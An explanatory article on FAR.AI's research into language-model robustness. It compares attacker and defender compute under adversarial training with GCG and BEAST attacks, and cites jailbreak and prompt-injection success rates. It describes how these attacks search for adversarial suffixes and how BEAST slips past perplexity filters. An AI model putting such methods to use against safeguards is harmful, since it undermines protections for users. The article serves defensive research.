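# Attacker and defender compute as a measure of language-model robustness: FAR.AI's scaling research

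## Adversarial attacks, scaling laws and the first results of July 2024

Adversarial robustness is how well a machine-learning model keeps behaving correctly when someone changes its input to make it fail. Researchers call such a change an adversarial attack. For example, a spammer might add a few odd words to an email so that a filter lets it through. In a jailbreak, a user rewords a request for dangerous instructions until a chatbot answers it. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will read while working for someone else. More than a decade of research, first on image classifiers and later on language models, has not produced a reliable defense.

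Between 2024 and 2025, Nikolaus Howe, Adam Gleave and coauthors at FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organization in Berkeley, California, came to measure a language model's robustness by how much computation an attacker needs to break it. They also measured how that amount grows as the defender uses more computation. They had started with the narrower question of whether increasing a model's size alone makes it harder to fool. The project reached its final form in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, which Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

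### Scoring an attack

The usual score is the attack success rate, which is the share of examples a model got right before the attack that it gets wrong afterwards. Suppose a spam filter flags 95 of 100 spam emails. A tester appends ten strange words to each of the 95, and the filter now lets 38 of them through. The attack success rate is 38 out of 95, or 40%. The rate excludes the five emails the filter missed before the attack because, as Howe and colleagues explain, those mistakes could come from a lack of ability rather than a lack of robustness.

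That 40% applies only to one way of choosing the words and one amount of effort. A tester who tries a thousand random strings per email and keeps whichever works will get a higher figure from the same filter than one who tries a single string. VentureBeat reported a real case from the system card (the safety documentation) of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single prompt-injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

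Choosing a better search method can matter as much as searching for longer. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defenses and searched extensively. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although the original papers had reported near-zero success rates for the majority. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a smaller gap when it compared fixed and adaptive attacks on a set of defenses for a small model, Qwen3-4B. The highest success rate was 21.7% on average with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. A low success rate under one fixed attack may therefore mostly reflect that the attacker stopped early.

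Defenders can respond with adversarial training. In the spam example, they take the 38 emails that got through, label them as spam, train the filter on them along with ordinary mail, then attack the new filter and repeat. This requires computation both to find the attacked examples and to train on them.

### What happens when both sides invest more

The idea of comparing the two budgets comes from security studies, where the offense–defense balance means the relative ease of attacking and defending. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, noted that some earlier definitions treated this balance as a fixed ratio. If an attacker needs $3 million to beat a defender who spends $1 million, such a definition implies that $6 million beats $2 million. They saw no reason to assume this and instead treated the expected success of an attack as a function of the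 attacker's investment *A* and the defender's investment *D*, so the balance can change as both grow.

Their model of software vulnerabilities shows how. A program contains *N* undiscovered flaws. Each side finds flaws at random, one per unit of effort, and the defender patches whatever it finds. The number of flaws left for the attacker to exploit is, on average,

$$E[S] = \min(A,N)\cdot\frac{N-\min(D,N)}{N}.$$

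If there are ten flaws and the attacker and defender each spend two units of effort, the attacker ends up with 1.6 usable flaws on average. With five units each it has 2.5, with eight it is back to 1.6, and with ten it has none. Growing investment helps the attacker at first, because the two sides rarely find the same flaws, and later helps the defender, who starts running out of flaws to patch. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling and also find it in a model of ground invasions.

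Language models may not have a second phase, because that result depends on a finite set of weak points that a defender can come close to covering. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 possible ten-token strings to append to an email, far too many to patch one at a time. Adversarial training can close the gap only if a model generalizes from the few attacked examples it has seen to the many it has not. The question is then how well models generalize, and whether larger models generalize better.

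People had already disagreed about that in 2022, when the AI safety organization Redwood Research published an adversarial-training project. Its first author, Daniel Ziegler, led Redwood's adversarial training team, according to AXRP's podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022). Redwood trained a classifier to catch story continuations in which anyone gets injured, and paid contractors to write passages it would miss. Training the classifier on several thousand of these passages increased the time a contractor with software tools needed to find a new failure from 13 minutes to 26.

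In the discussion under Redwood's announcement, a reader objected that this was only a doubling, and that the first doubling was probably the easiest. A member of the team agreed that offense was winning for now, but thought model size was a large part of the reason. The 4,900 tool-assisted examples were not many for a model with 304 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and the team member argued that much bigger models should learn far more from each example. Bigger models would also cost more to build, so even heavy spending on adversarial training would be small by comparison. Neither side had data across model sizes. FAR.AI's researchers later set out to collect some, and in their acknowledgments they thank Ziegler for a conversation that helped focus an early version of the project on how robustness scales.

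FAR.AI's work on the board game Go gave reason to doubt that greater skill brings robustness. Go programs play far better than any human, yet amateurs can beat them with a "cyclic" attack, which exploits the programs' misjudgment of stones arranged in a ring. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried three defenses on KataGo, the strongest open-source program: adding cyclic positions to its training, alternating attack and defense for nine rounds, and changing the type of neural network. Each defense failed against newly trained opponents. After the nine rounds, one new opponent won 81% of its games despite being trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the defended program, though it did worse when that program searched more moves. According to *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's summary of the work, the new attacks did take more computation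 to find than attacks on an undefended KataGo.

### Why a scaling law for robustness

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's performance from the resources that went into it. Scaling laws became central to AI in 2020, when Kaplan and colleagues showed that a language model's size, amount of training data and training compute together predict its performance accurately. Scaling laws are typically power laws, in which every tenfold increase in a resource cuts the error by the same percentage. If going from 1 to 10 units of compute lowers the error from 4.0 to 3.2, going from 10 to 100 should lower it to about 2.6. A developer can therefore estimate the result of a training run before paying for it.

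Larger models do worse on some tasks, such as answering questions about common misconceptions, as Howe, Zając and colleagues (2024) point out in *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, their plain-language account of the July results. Earlier evidence on whether size improves robustness was mixed. Image classifiers had become more robust with larger models and more data. Ganguli and colleagues found in 2022 that larger language models were somewhat harder for human testers to break, but they compared only three sizes, too few to establish a trend.

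### The July 2024 experiments

Howe et al. (2024) used many more model sizes in *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness*, a workshop paper at that year's ICML. They chose Pythia, a family of ten open models with similar architectures, trained in the same way on the same public text. The Pythia models are weak by commercial standards, but because they are so uniform, a difference between two of them is more likely to come from size. They nominally range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The researchers replaced the layer that produces text with one that chooses between two labels, which left models of 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters.

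They then trained each model on four yes-or-no tasks:

- Spam: is this email spam?
- IMDB: is this movie review positive?
- PasswordMatch: does the user's string match the one in the prompt?
- WordLength: which of two words is longer?

These tasks all test classifiers rather than a chatbot's refusal of dangerous requests, which is the case most people worry about. The research used classifiers because their errors are unambiguous, whereas people and automated judges disagree about whether a chatbot's answer is really harmful. Gleave (2024) said in an October talk, *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, that with a classifier one only has to check whether the label was right before the attack and wrong after it. The attacks also leave the correct answer unchanged, since a spam email with ten strange tokens at the end is still spam.

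Classification is also simple enough for tiny models. Howe and colleagues report that even the 7.6-million-parameter model reaches 98% accuracy on Spam, compared with 99% for the largest, so comparing them under attack is fair. But because the tasks are classification, the results apply most directly to moderation filters and similar classifiers, and they may not carry over to open-ended conversation.

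Both attacks append ten tokens to the text and leave the rest unchanged. The random-token attack draws ten tokens at random, checks whether the model now gives the wrong label, and draws again until it succeeds or runs out of tries. It needs only the model's answers. Greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG, needs access to the model's internals. It starts with an arbitrary string and computes the gradient, a measure of how small changes to each token would affect the model's error. It uses the gradient to shortlist single-token replacements, tests them, keeps the best and repeats. The researchers ran GCG separately on every example, which makes it stronger than a search for one string that works on all examples. They used only 10 iterations during adversarial training and 30 for a stronger test. By comparison, Nasr and colleagues give a standard GCG run as 500 steps, with 512 queries to the model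 at each step.

### Size without a defense

Without adversarial training, larger models were only slightly and inconsistently more robust. On movie reviews, the median success rate of the GCG attack twice rose from one model to the next larger one. On Spam, models above 100 million parameters were markedly more robust than smaller ones, but robustness then improved little until about 1 billion. The workshop paper's abstract describes the benefit of size without defenses as "little to no", which is slightly less favorable than the "weak & noisy" of the plain-language account.

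To see how much of this was luck, the researchers would ideally have trained several copies of each Pythia model from scratch, but only one copy of each size existed. Instead they took checkpoints, saved copies of a model, from the last 3% of its pretraining (the original training on general text) and turned each one into a classifier. These copies had received nearly the same amount of pretraining and did about equally well on ordinary inputs, yet their robustness varied a great deal. Howe and colleagues concluded that such random factors could affect robustness more than a doubling in model size, and sometimes more than a tenfold increase. Their explanation is that training can produce many solutions that work equally well on clean data, only some of which happen to resist attack. They ran this check only on models up to about 1 billion parameters. The smaller ones varied less, but perhaps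 only because the attack already succeeded against them nearly every time.

### Size with adversarial training

Adversarial training produced much clearer trends. The researchers began with 2,000 clean examples and added 200 attacked ones in each round, on models up to about 1 billion parameters. Larger models became robust in fewer rounds. They were also consistently more robust than smaller ones, except for one reversal between the two smallest models on movie reviews. When the team extended training from 10 rounds to 30, the attack success rate leveled off at lower values for larger models. The team did not find a simple formula like Kaplan's. Howe and colleagues suggest that two orders of magnitude in model size may be too narrow a range to reveal one, and that the success rate is an awkward measure because it flattens out near 0 and 100%.

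Larger models were also more robust to attacks that were not used in their training. After the models had trained for 10 rounds against 10-iteration GCG on movie reviews, the 30-iteration version succeeded less than 20% of the time against the larger models and around 50% of the time against the smaller ones. On Spam the gap was narrower, and the attack's success rate against the smaller models fell below 30%. In a harder test, the models were trained only against random tokens and then attacked with GCG. Robustness improved in models above around 100 million parameters but barely changed in smaller ones. The researchers guess that larger models learn a general rule, such as ignoring the last ten tokens if they look strange. If so, the generalization is limited, because every attack in the July experiments put its tokens in the same place.

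These results confirm the first half of the Redwood researcher's prediction, that bigger models learn more from each attacked example. This matters most when examples are scarce, as they were for Redwood, whose contractors needed many minutes to find each one. When a computer generates the examples, the defender has to consider total compute, and each round on a larger model uses more of it. The small models might have caught up if they had received the same amount of compute instead of the same number of rounds.

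In the July paper's one comparison of this kind, eight rounds on a 17.6-million-parameter model gave better robustness than four rounds on a 44.7-million-parameter model. In an appendix to that version, Howe and colleagues calculate the compute by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training batches, with eight examples per batch. Four rounds take 1,250 batches and eight take 2,900, so the larger model needs about 55.9 billion parameter updates and the smaller one 51.0 billion, roughly 9% fewer.

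The calculation leaves out the compute used to search for attacked examples, but including it would probably not change the order. If every round involves the same number of searches, and the compute for each search is proportional to the model's size, eight rounds on the smaller model still take about a fifth less compute than four on the larger. But this comparison covers only one pair of models, both tiny, and counts only the defender's compute. The researchers did not express the attacker's compute in the same unit until October.

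## October 2024: counting attack and defense in the same unit

In October 2024 the FAR.AI team began counting both sides' compute in the same unit, the FLOP. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) used it in *Effects of Scale on Language Model Robustness* to estimate how much more compute an attacker needs to break a model after its defender has put more compute into adversarial training. This forerunner of the team's ICML paper kept the Pythia models and the ten-token attacks from July and added two tasks, in which a classifier picks the more helpful or the more harmless of two chatbot replies.

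### Counting the FLOPs

The counting rules come from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). For each token a model reads, it multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total. These are two operations per parameter, so a model with *N* parameters uses about 2*N* FLOPs per token. Reading *D* tokens this way, called a forward pass, takes about 2*ND* FLOPs. A backward pass, which computes gradients from the model's error, takes about twice as many, or 4*ND*. Training needs both passes, so training on *D* tokens takes about 6*ND*.

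These approximations are rougher for small models. Kaplan and colleagues leave out the compute used to compare each token with the others in the text, which grows with the text's length. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) lists the layer sizes needed to calculate this missing compute. At 2,048 tokens, the length used in Pythia's pretraining, it would add about 3% to a forward pass of the 12-billion-parameter model and about a third to one of the 70-million-parameter model. Even an error of a third is minor here, because attack and defense compute differ by factors of thousands.

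Each step of a GCG attack takes one forward and one backward pass to get the gradient, then one forward pass for every replacement it tests. Howe and colleagues test 128 replacements per step. If every pass covers the whole text, a step on a text of *L* tokens costs

$$2NL + 4NL + 128\cdot 2NL = 262NL.$$

For a 200-token email and a 1-billion-parameter model, that is about 5.2 × 10^13 FLOPs.

Defense compute includes both the search for attacked examples and the training itself. The researchers recorded how many passes each round used and applied the rules above. The search can easily take more compute than the training. If a round trains on 1,000 texts and runs ten GCG steps on each of 200 texts, the search takes 524,000*NL* and the training 6,000*NL*, a ratio of almost 90 to 1. A program that reuses its work on the unchanged part of each text would use less compute for the search, though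 probably still more than for the training.

The team counts attack compute per example, dividing the FLOPs used to attack the whole test set by the number of texts in it. They do this to find out how much compute an attacker would need for a chance of breaking the model once. They therefore compare the compute for a defender's entire adversarial training with the compute for one attempt on one text.

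### Dividing by pretraining compute

Each attack step costs more on a larger model simply because the model is larger. To see whether larger models also take more steps to break, Howe and colleagues divide attack compute by the model's pretraining compute. Biderman and colleagues trained every Pythia model on about 300 billion tokens, so pretraining cost about 6 × (3 × 10^11) × *N*, or 1.8 × 10^12 × *N*, FLOPs. For the 200-token email, one GCG step as a fraction of that is

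$$\frac{262\cdot 200\cdot N}{1.8\times10^{12}\cdot N}\approx 2.9\times10^{-8}.$$

The *N* cancels, so ten steps equal the same fraction for every model in the family. If a larger model takes a larger fraction to break, the attacker needed more steps.

The researchers also used this property to correct for a bug that sometimes undercounted an attack's FLOPs when their code ran on several GPUs. The bug affected only the 11.6-billion-parameter model, and they scaled up that model's figures until the same number of steps gave the same fraction as for the other models.

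The same fraction of pretraining compute represents different amounts of compute for different models. One ten-millionth is about 1,500 times as many FLOPs for the largest Pythia classifier as for the smallest. The fraction also depends on how long the developer trained the model. If the developer had used 3 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion, the same attack would be a tenth as large a fraction, although it would use just as many FLOPs. Within a single model, however, dividing the attacker's and defender's compute by the same number changes neither the ratio between them nor how fast one grows with the other.

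### How success rises with attack compute

Success rates flatten near 0 and 100%, so the team now plotted the odds of success instead. If an attack works on 20% of examples, its odds are 0.2/0.8, or one success for every four failures. With odds and attack compute both on logarithmic scales, the results fell close to straight lines. Gleave pointed out how straight they were when he showed them to an audience that month.

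Let *p* be the success rate and κ the attack compute as a fraction of pretraining compute. A straight line with steepness *a* and intercept *b* means that

$$\log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}=a\log_{10}\kappa+b,$$

and raising 10 to the power of each side gives

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=10^{b}\,\kappa^{a}.$$

Doubling the compute therefore multiplies the odds by 2^*a*. Suppose an attack succeeds 2% of the time, which is odds of 0.0204. If *a* = 1, doubling the compute doubles the odds to 0.0408, a success rate of 3.9%. If *a* = 0.5, the odds rise only 1.41-fold, and the success rate is 2.8%. Raising the success rate from 2% to 50% requires a 49-fold increase in the odds. That takes 49 times as much compute if *a* = 1, but 49 squared, or about 2,400 times as much, if *a* = 0.5.

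When successes are rare, 1 − *p* is close to 1, so the success rate follows a power law, roughly 10^*b* κ^*a*. When success is nearly certain, the failure rate also shrinks as a power law.

On most tasks, attacks on larger models needed a larger fraction of pretraining compute to reach the same success rate, and *a* was smaller, so the attacker gained less from each doubling of compute. Two artificial tasks were exceptions. Model size made little difference to either measure on WordLength, and little difference to *a* on PasswordMatch.

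### From success rates to a slope

These curves describe models that have stopped training. To include the defender's compute, Howe and colleagues choose a target attack success rate (5% in their main plot for the IMDB film reviews) and estimate how much compute the attacker needs to reach it after different amounts of adversarial training.

GCG runs in whole steps, so a test rarely breaks exactly 5% of the examples. If 16 steps break 3% and 32 steps break 8%, the researchers interpolate to estimate where 5% falls. That is at about 23 steps if the straight-line relation holds between the two measurements. They repeat this for models saved at successive stages of adversarial training. Each saved model gives one point, with the defense compute spent so far on the horizontal axis and the attack compute needed on the vertical axis.

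On logarithmic axes these points also lie roughly along a line. Its slope, *s*, is the growth rate of the attacker's cost:

$$C_{\text{attack}} \propto C_{\text{defense}}^{\,s}.$$

At a slope of 1, doubling the defense compute doubles the compute the attacker needs, which the researchers call parity. A slope above 1 would favor the defender. At a slope of 0.5, doubling the defense compute means the attacker needs only 41% more, and multiplying the defense compute by 100 means the attacker needs only ten times as much.

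### The gap in absolute cost

Two budgets can grow at the same rate and still be very far apart. A Pythia model with 1 billion parameters took about 1.8 × 10^21 FLOPs to pretrain. (The model that Biderman and colleagues label 1.0B has 806 million parameters without its embeddings, the parameters that turn tokens into numbers and back. Counting only those would lower the figure by about a fifth.) Suppose, for illustration, that the defender has spent a thousandth of that on adversarial training and the attacker then needs a ten-millionth to reach the target:

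| | Share of pretraining compute | FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1 | 1.8 × 10^21 |
| Adversarial training | 10^-3 | 1.8 × 10^18 |
| One attack attempt | 10^-7 | 1.8 × 10^14 |

The attempt uses about as much compute as three and a half GCG steps on the 200-token email, and the defender has used 10,000 times as much. At a slope of 1, the ratio stays at 10,000 however much compute both sides use. At a slope of 0.5, it rises to about 14,000 after the defender first doubles its compute. Even at a slope of 1.5, the two sides' compute would be equal only after the defender had increased its own by a factor of 10^8, to 100,000 times the compute used in pretraining.

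This ratio makes the defender's position look worse than it is in one respect. The defender runs adversarial training once, and the result works against every attacker. After 10,000 attempts, the attackers have together used as much compute as the defender, and a filter on a large email service could face far more attempts than that.

On the other hand, an attacker may need only one success. At a 5% success rate, an attacker who can try a new text after each failure needs 20 attempts on average. If the attempts are independent, 59 of them give a 95% chance of at least one success. In the example, 20 attempts take 3.6 × 10^15 FLOPs, so the defender has still used 500 times as much compute. A 5% target suits this kind of attacker better than a spammer, who earns little if 95% of the emails fail to get through.

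Howe and colleagues reported that an attack in their experiments took orders of magnitude less compute than adversarial training, and concluded that training robust models would become practical only with better algorithms.

### What the October experiments found

Adversarial training improved robustness with far less compute than increasing model size did. The team adversarially trained models of up to 2.6 billion parameters, giving the smaller ones more rounds, and checked that they still did well on ordinary inputs. On Spam, a 12-step GCG attack initially succeeded more than half the time against all but one of the models. After five rounds of training, it succeeded less than 10% of the time against every model, and 1% or less against the three largest.

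Against a stronger 128-step attack, adversarial training that used less than 2% as much compute as pretraining cut the success rate from 95% to 2%. Increasing model size alone helped most on IMDB, where 3,000% more pretraining compute lowered the success rate of a fixed attack from 99% to 15%. Adversarial training reduced the odds of a successful attack about 930-fold, compared with about 560-fold for size, and used at least 1,500 times less compute relative to pretraining. On Spam, the attack succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million, so size was not a reliable defense.

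An attacker that rarely succeeds with 128 steps can still run more. On Spam, adversarial training helped with this too, as the attacker then gained much less from each increase in compute. But the slopes, which also account for the defender's compute, were less encouraging. They were near 1 for the smaller models on Spam and typically below 1 on IMDB, where the attacker could keep up by increasing its compute more slowly than the defender. Howe and colleagues concluded that adversarial training alone would not solve robustness, even for larger models.

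Gleave summarized the relationship more favorably in the October 25 talk. To make an attacker spend twice as much, Gleave told the audience, "You just have to spend twice as much on adversarial training," which describes a slope of 1. The ten-minute talk covered only the Spam and Harmless tasks. The statement fits the smaller models on Spam, but it is too strong as a general rule, since on IMDB doubling the defense compute would typically less than double the compute an attacker needs. The paper's introduction has the same inconsistency. Howe and colleagues write that the compute needed for an attack on IMDB grows at a "sublinear rate", and then that scaling adversarial training "proportionally increases the cost of attack". They may have meant only that attack compute rises steadily on a logarithmic plot.

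Gleave described a slope of 1 but called the balance "still very offense dominated", because defense took orders of magnitude more compute than attack. Gleave also thought that model size changed the balance little, since larger models are harder to exploit but also more valuable to exploit. The claim about value is a judgment about attackers' motives, which the experiments did not measure. Despite the attackers' advantage, Gleave urged the developers of the most advanced models to consider adversarial training, calling it "low hanging fruit" for companies with far more compute than FAR.AI.

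## The 2025 paper: what happens when both sides double their compute

In February 2025 the FAR.AI team revised the October paper, and in July it presented the final version at ICML. The main result had become worse for defenders. If attacker and defender both doubled their compute, the attacker gained the advantage at every model size in the main experiment. But larger models took more compute to attack, even relative to their pretraining compute, and Howe and colleagues argued that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if this trend continued.

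### New models, a new attack and a test of refusals

In the October talk, Gleave had conceded that the Pythia models were small and poor, and said better ones were coming. The revision added Qwen2.5, a much more capable family of open models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. Its developers have not released the training data, so a difference between two Qwen2.5 models is less likely to come from size alone than a difference between two Pythia models.

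Qwen2.5 also received far more pretraining. Howe et al. estimate 10.5 trillion tokens for most sizes, 35 times as many as Pythia. One GCG step on a 200-token text therefore takes about 8 × 10^-10 of a Qwen2.5 model's pretraining compute, compared with 2.9 × 10^-8 for Pythia. An attack that uses a smaller share of pretraining compute on Qwen2.5 than on Pythia may take just as many steps.

The new attack, BEAST, builds a string of 25 tokens from left to right without gradients. At each step it holds seven candidate strings, samples seven possible next tokens for each, and keeps the seven best of the resulting 49. The tokens come from a small language model, so the string should look more like ordinary text than a GCG string does. This helps it get past perplexity filters, which reject text that a language model rates as very improbable. BEAST raised the peak perplexity of only two of the 21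 texts the team checked.

The team also tested whether an attack could make chat models answer harmful requests from the StrongREJECT collection. GPT-4o judged the answers, and the team counted only requests that a model had refused before the attack. Qwen2.5 chat models resisted better with each increase in size. Howe and colleagues think this is because the chat models had already received safety training, and they compare the pattern to the one in adversarially trained classifiers. However, the smallest model refused only 56% of the requests before the attack, compared with 98% for the largest, so the team did not test every model on the same set of requests.

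### Size without a defense

Before adversarial training, the effect of model size still depended on the task. The Pythia results resembled those from October. Size greatly improved robustness on IMDB, but on Spam one model was easier to attack than another about a fiftieth of its size. Among the Qwen2.5 classifiers, size seemed to help on Harmless but not on Spam.

Howe and colleagues suggest that Qwen2.5's training data may explain the Spam result. Larger models wrote much of that data, and learning from it may have given the small models similar robustness on easy tasks. They did not test this explanation.

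By contrast, more attack compute raised the success rate smoothly for every model and attack. As before, larger Pythia models took more GCG steps to break. Qwen2.5 models of different sizes took about the same number, which matters for the long-run argument below.

### The training loop

In each round of adversarial training, the team attacks 200 examples and adds the results, correctly labeled, to a growing pool. The model then trains on 1,000 examples, of which 200 are attacked and 800 are clean in the first round. From the fourth round on, 800 are attacked examples from the pool, and Howe et al. favor recent ones and those on which the model's error is largest. The clean examples are necessary because, as Gleave explained, a model trained only on attacked ones forgets the original task.

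The attack grows from 8 GCG steps to 64 during training, since an attack of fixed strength would soon stop finding failures. The team gives smaller models more rounds to keep total compute similar across sizes. The smallest Pythia model gets 60 rounds, a 1-billion-parameter model gets eight and the largest gets five.

This schedule makes it harder to compare models by round, because the number of attack steps depends on the fraction of training a model has completed. In the fifth round, the largest model trains on 64-step attacks, while the smallest, with 55 rounds to go, trains on attacks of about 13 steps. Both have trained on the same number of attacked examples, but the largest model's were harder.

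### What training achieved

Howe and colleagues report that on Spam, adversarial training with just 0.001% of pretraining compute cut the attack success rate from 50% to under 10% at the same attack strength. By the team's own counting rules, a full round on 200-token emails would take about 0.005%, so the true share may have been somewhat higher, though still tiny.

Larger models became robust in fewer rounds but used more FLOPs. The uneven attack schedule may explain part of their lead in rounds, but probably not all of it, because larger models also needed fewer rounds in the July paper, where every model trained on attacks of the same strength. The FLOPs result settles a question that the July paper had examined with only one pair of models. A round on a model with ten times as many parameters takes about ten times the compute, and the larger models did not save enough rounds to offset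 this. A developer who wants only a robust spam filter, and has a fixed budget for adversarial training, may do better with a small model.

### Protection against unfamiliar attacks

Defenders rarely know exactly which attack they will face, so the team first tested its models against GCG with 128 steps, twice the maximum used in training. Every model had become more robust to this stronger attack. Larger Pythia models kept their initial lead but improved no faster than small ones.

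The training attacks always put their strings at the end of the text, so a model might have learned only to ignore the last ten tokens. To test this, the team inserted the strings 90% of the way through the text. Larger models still became steadily more robust, but in the October version of this test, the smallest Spam model stopped improving and the smallest IMDB model got worse. The difficulty of the task also mattered, as the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model had some protection against the moved strings on Spam but not on the harder Harmless task.

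When the team put the strings at the start of the text, the protection did not carry over, so even the larger models had learned a defense that depended on position. This is a serious gap for defenses against prompt injection, because an attacker can hide instructions anywhere in a web page.

### Every slope below 1

The main figure covers nine Pythia models, from 7.6 million to 6.7 billion parameters, attacked with GCG on Spam. It shows how much compute an attacker needs per example to succeed 2% of the time, as the defender uses more compute for adversarial training. The slope is below 1 for every model.

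Let *A* be the attack compute and *D* the defense compute, both as shares of pretraining compute, and let *N* be the number of parameters. A straight line on the figure's logarithmic axes then means that

$$A=k(N)\,D^{s},$$

where *s* is the slope and *k*(*N*) sets the height of the line for a model of that size. Take *s* = 0.5 as an illustration. If the defender doubles its compute ten times, *D* grows 1,024-fold. *A* grows by the square root of that, 32-fold, which is only five doublings. An attacker who also doubles ten times ends up with 32 times as much compute as it needs to keep its 2% success rate, and can use the surplus to succeed more often.

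The long-run argument depends on *k*(*N*). In the main figure, the lines for larger models lie further up and to the left, so an attacker needs a larger share of pretraining compute to break a larger model after the same share of adversarial training. Dividing both sides by *D* shows how the two effects combine:

$$\frac{A}{D}=\frac{k(N)}{D^{1-s}}.$$

More adversarial training lowers this ratio when *s* is below 1, and a larger model raises it if its *k*(*N*) is higher. The ratio improves for the defender only if *k*(*N*) grows faster than *D*^(1−*s*).

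Here is an example, again with *s* = 0.5. Only its starting values are meant to lie within the range of the figure's axes:

| | Defense share *D* | Attack share *A* | *A*/*D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10^-4 | 10^-7 | 1/1,000 |
| 100 times more defense, same model | 10^-2 | 10^-6 | 1/10,000 |
| 100 times more defense, model with 10 times higher *k* | 10^-2 | 10^-5 | 1/1,000 |

The tenfold increase in *k* only returns the defender to the starting ratio. A defender who instead keeps *D* at a constant share of pretraining benefits from any increase in *k*. Howe and colleagues also suggest that a sufficiently large model could take more compute to attack than to defend. If the ratio starts at 1/1,000, *k* would have to grow more than 1,000-fold for that to happen.

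The break-even model size depends on how quickly *k* rises with the number of parameters, *N*. Suppose the 6.7-billion-parameter model is at the starting point in the table. If *k* grows in proportion to *N*, the two sides break even at 6.7 trillion parameters. If it grows with the square root of *N*, they break even at 6.7 quadrillion. Both figures exclude the compute the defender would need to pretrain the larger model, which is fair only if the developer would have built it anyway.

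### Would the trend continue?

The long-run argument has the least evidence for the largest models, where it matters most. Every model above about 1.6 billion parameters gets five rounds under the rule for setting the number of rounds, so the lines for the two largest models in the main figure are each based on about five stages of adversarial training. The 11.6-billion-parameter model is missing from the figure. The 2% target also makes individual points noisy. If the team used its usual 500 validation texts, 2% is ten successful attacks, and a few unusual emails could shift a point noticeably.

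There is also some tension within the paper. Howe and colleagues write in the February abstract that adversarial training "becomes more and more effective on larger models", but they report in the appendix that models within each family improve at comparable rates from their starting robustness. The larger models' lead seems to come mostly from before adversarial training and from its first round, and they then keep that lead without widening it. This is compatible with the long-run argument, which requires only that each larger model start out more robust. But the forecast then depends on the starting lead continuing to grow with model size, and that lead was unreliable among undefended models.

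The slopes could also work against the defender. In October the team thought larger models might have lower slopes on Spam. Suppose a large model takes ten times as much compute to attack as a small one, but its slope is 0.5 and the small model's is 0.7. As both receive more adversarial training, the large model's lead shrinks, and it disappears once defense compute has grown 100,000-fold. Both that point and the long run in which the defender is supposed to win are far beyond the range of the experiments.

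Results on other tasks and models give mixed support. The October curves for Spam and IMDB, at a 5% success rate, also showed that larger models took more compute to attack relative to their pretraining compute. Larger Qwen2.5 models were also harder to attack after a small amount of adversarial training on Harmless. In the 128-step test, however, the Qwen2.5 sizes differed less than the Pythia sizes. This weaker size effect is a reason for caution because Qwen2.5 is much closer to current commercial models, although the Qwen2.5 models also covered a much narrower range of sizes.

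The appendix has more plots of attack against defense compute, for IMDB, Harmless, BEAST and strings placed 90% of the way through the text. The plots have lines marking a slope of 1, but the captions give no estimated slopes. The Harmless plots are also hard to interpret. The smallest Pythia model classifies only 59% of ordinary Harmless examples correctly and the largest 69%, while guessing would get about half right. The models probably favored many of their correct answers only narrowly, so a weak attack could reverse them.

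The attacker's present advantage is thus much better supported than the defender's future one. In their plain-language summary for ICML, Howe and colleagues likewise say that the attacker "has the advantage" at all sizes studied and that the defender "might ultimately" have it with significantly larger models.

### What changed between versions

| Question | July 2024 | October 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
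| Does size help without a defense? | Slightly and inconsistently | Usually, but not reliably | Not consistently |
| Which models gain more against GCG from random-token training? | Larger | Smaller | Smaller |
| What is the slope? | Not measured | Near 1 for smaller models on Spam, typically below 1 on IMDB | Below 1 at every size in the main figure |
| Does size shift the balance? | Not measured | Little, according to Gleave | Perhaps toward defense in the long run |

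The results for random-token training reversed between July and October. In July, four rounds of it brought GCG's success rate below 25% on models with more than 100 million parameters, while smaller models remained vulnerable. The July paper suggested that only sufficiently large models might gain this kind of protection. In October, the success rate fell below 50% for only one model across two tasks, and the smaller models improved more. Howe et al. now suspect that smaller models rely on simple cues, so seeing any odd endings helps them, while larger models need to train on more sophisticated attacks.

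The October test used a much stronger attack than the July test (128 GCG steps instead of 10), which may be a simpler explanation for the reversal. Random-token training could be enough to protect a large model from a brief search but not from a long one. Larger models also started out more robust in the October test, which left them less room to improve. In both later versions, training on a weak attack gives little protection against a much stronger one.

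The slope changed less than it appears to. In October the team used a 5% target and described the smaller models on Spam as roughly at parity. The 2025 figure uses a 2% target, and its slopes are below 1. The October curves had also shown the shift with model size, but in 2025 the researchers gave it more weight and extended it into a forecast.

### Limits of the study

Howe et al. studied adversarial training in its simplest form, and other methods could change the balance between attacker and defender. For example, they did not test latent-space adversarial training, in which the defender alters the numbers inside the model instead of searching for tokens. This could use far less compute, because the search for attacked examples accounts for nearly all of the defense compute.

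A latent-space method needs only one forward and one backward pass per step, which takes 6*NL* FLOPs on a text of *L* tokens. Ten steps take 60*NL*, compared with 16,768*NL* for 64 steps of GCG. If the two methods gave equal protection, the defender's compute would fall by a factor of more than 100. The slope could stay below 1, but the attacker would start with a much smaller advantage.

The study also leaves out layered defenses, in which an attack has to get past several safeguards, such as an input filter, a robust model and a check on the output. The researchers judged perplexity filtering impractical on its own but thought it could be useful alongside other defenses. The compute needed to defeat a whole system could grow differently from the compute needed to defeat any one part.

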